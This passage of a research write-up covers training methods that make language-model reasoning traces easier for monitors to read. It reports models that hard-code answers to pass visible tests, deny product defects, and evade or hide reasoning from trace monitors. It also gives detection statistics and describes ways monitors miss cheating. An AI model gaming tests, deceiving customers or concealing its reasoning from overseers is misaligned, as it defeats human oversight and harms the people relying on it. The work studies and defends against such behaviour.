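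The second model was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor. The third was a copy of GPT-OSS-120B in a simulated customer-support job. The researchers used a method by Haskins and colleagues to fine-tune it, first on documents that taught it to conceal product defects, then on documents about a trace monitor and the threat of shutdown. The model became harder to monitor, although none of the documents showed concealed reasoning and no reward depended on its traces. A developer that filters only example traces could miss this kind of influence.

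| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with misbehaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of these the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Misbehaviour that escaped, as a share of attempts | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

Misbehaviour here means cheating on the programming tests or denying a defect when the product has one. The last row follows from the other two. In coding, the monitor flagged 3.9% of attempts that involved no cheating, up from 2.9%, while the share of fully correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Longer traces don't explain the coding result, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a model rewarded for writing traces of about the same length.

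Neither model recovered completely. The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating in coding, and the support model still denied defects more often than the original model, which had done so in only 0.7% of cases. The exact detection rate also depends on the set-up. In another analysis in the paper, the rate for the support model rose from 24.3% to 65.8%.

The models improved in two ways. Anwar and colleagues call one "revelation", where the model still misbehaves but its trace now shows the misbehavior. In one task, converting degrees to radians, the original Qwen model described the general formula and then wrote a program that worked only for the two visible tests. After training, one version produced a similar program but wrote in its trace that the program handled only those cases, and the monitor flagged it.

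The other is "replacement", where the model switches to different reasoning and better behaviour. When the researchers gave the original Qwen model traces from the retrained versions, it wrote fully correct code 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% using its own. The retrained versions reached 48.2% with the same traces. Most of the improvement in coding therefore came from writing traces that the original model could already use well.

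The constraint is important. Without it, the monitor caught 54.5% of the coding model's cheating but also flagged 20.1% of the other attempts, and only 20.7% of programs were fully correct. In customer support, removing the constraint eliminated the denials, so a looser constraint isn't always worse, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which result to expect.

### Effects on undegraded models

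Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. They trained a separate copy for each of three sets of harmful requests and tested it on held-out requests from the same set. A monitor was given the request and the start of a trace, and predicted whether the reply would be safe. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe replies and on unsafe replies, so guessing gives 50%.

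| Set of requests | Balanced accuracy, before | After | Unsafe replies, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% | 25.7% | 19.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% | 31.1% | 22.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% | 21.9% | 22.8% |

The traces became slightly shorter, so the monitor wasn't simply getting more text. Part of the gain came from fewer false alarms after training, meaning cases where the model wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer. Cutting the traces short affected the answers no more than it had before training, so there is no sign that the written reasoning had more influence on them.

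Results for larger undegraded models are less convincing. For GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to as much as 45.5%, a difference well within the margin of error. Accuracy barely changed.

### Does this avoid the objection to training traces?

The argument against optimising traces is that a model may learn to satisfy whoever reads them. This reward is computed from the model's own probabilities, so training doesn't teach the model which phrases a monitor flags. The reward also reverses the incentive in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where a successful cheat earned nothing if the monitor found it in the trace. In the example above, a trace that reveals the hard-coding scores 0.85 bits, while one that conceals it scores −2.32.

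OpenAI describes the trace as a private space where a model can think anything without punishment. Mutual information training does put pressure on the trace, but it penalises traces that poorly predict the output rather than particular thoughts.

This answers the most serious part of the objection, but the method rewards information about what the model does, not why. In the earlier example, the model copied 408 from an answer key while writing out the multiplication. It answers 408 every time, so the trace can't reduce uncertainty about the answer, and mentioning the key gets no reward. Training could make traces reveal hard-coded programs and still leave out why a model gave a right answer.

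A trace could also earn the reward by just stating the answer. On 50 science questions, Anwar and colleagues found that the answer alone scored 0.103 per output token and the original reasoning scored 0.100, so the reward does little to stop reasoning from shrinking to just the answer. In the experiments it mostly didn't shrink, perhaps because of habits from earlier training. The coding model copied its output into 34.7% of its traces, but deleting the copies only lowered the share of cheating caught from 37.4% to 35.6%.

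The constraint could also preserve existing private meanings. If a model already uses "vantage" to mean the grader, the constraint makes training less likely to change what follows that word. A developer should therefore probably apply the method before a model's vocabulary drifts, or correct the vocabulary first. Anwar and colleagues treat illegible wording as a separate problem that still needs work.

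There is little sign that the training makes models better at hiding information on request, which is another concern. On CoT-Control's science questions, compliance adjusted for trace length went from 6.1% in the compressed model to 6.0% or 7.0%, depending on the budget. However, the score combines all kinds of control, not just hiding information.

The method rewards agreement between trace and output, so developers who use it should keep other checks out of training, such as tests of whether a hidden hint influenced an answer. Anwar and colleagues also want tests of whether the gains persist through further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. Extending the method to agents will take a lot of compute, because it requires scoring alternative continuations of long tasks.

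### Follow-up questions

A monitor can also question the model after it has finished. Guan and colleagues found that models were easier to monitor when the monitor could ask follow-up questions and read the traces of the replies. A monitor might ask which theorem a proof relied on, or whether a warning in the prompt affected the answer. The new trace may contain a detail that the first one omitted, and the developer can get it without training the model.

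The amount of extra work depends on how many attempts the monitor asks about. In the earlier example, where the monitor flagged 80 cheating attempts and 45 honest ones, questioning the model about those 125 could clear some of the honest ones but can't reveal the 20 cheating attempts the monitor missed. To find those, the monitor would have to ask about unflagged attempts as well.

The replies may not be reliable. Each reply is new reasoning, so it can be a plausible reconstruction of why the model acted as it did. A model that concealed something deliberately may conceal it again. Developers can measure reliability by changing a prompt in a way that affects the answer, then asking the model about both the real influence and an invented one. They should also keep the replies out of the reward, or the model may learn which explanations satisfy the questioner.

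Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, which could reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down even when asked. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cautions that such tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
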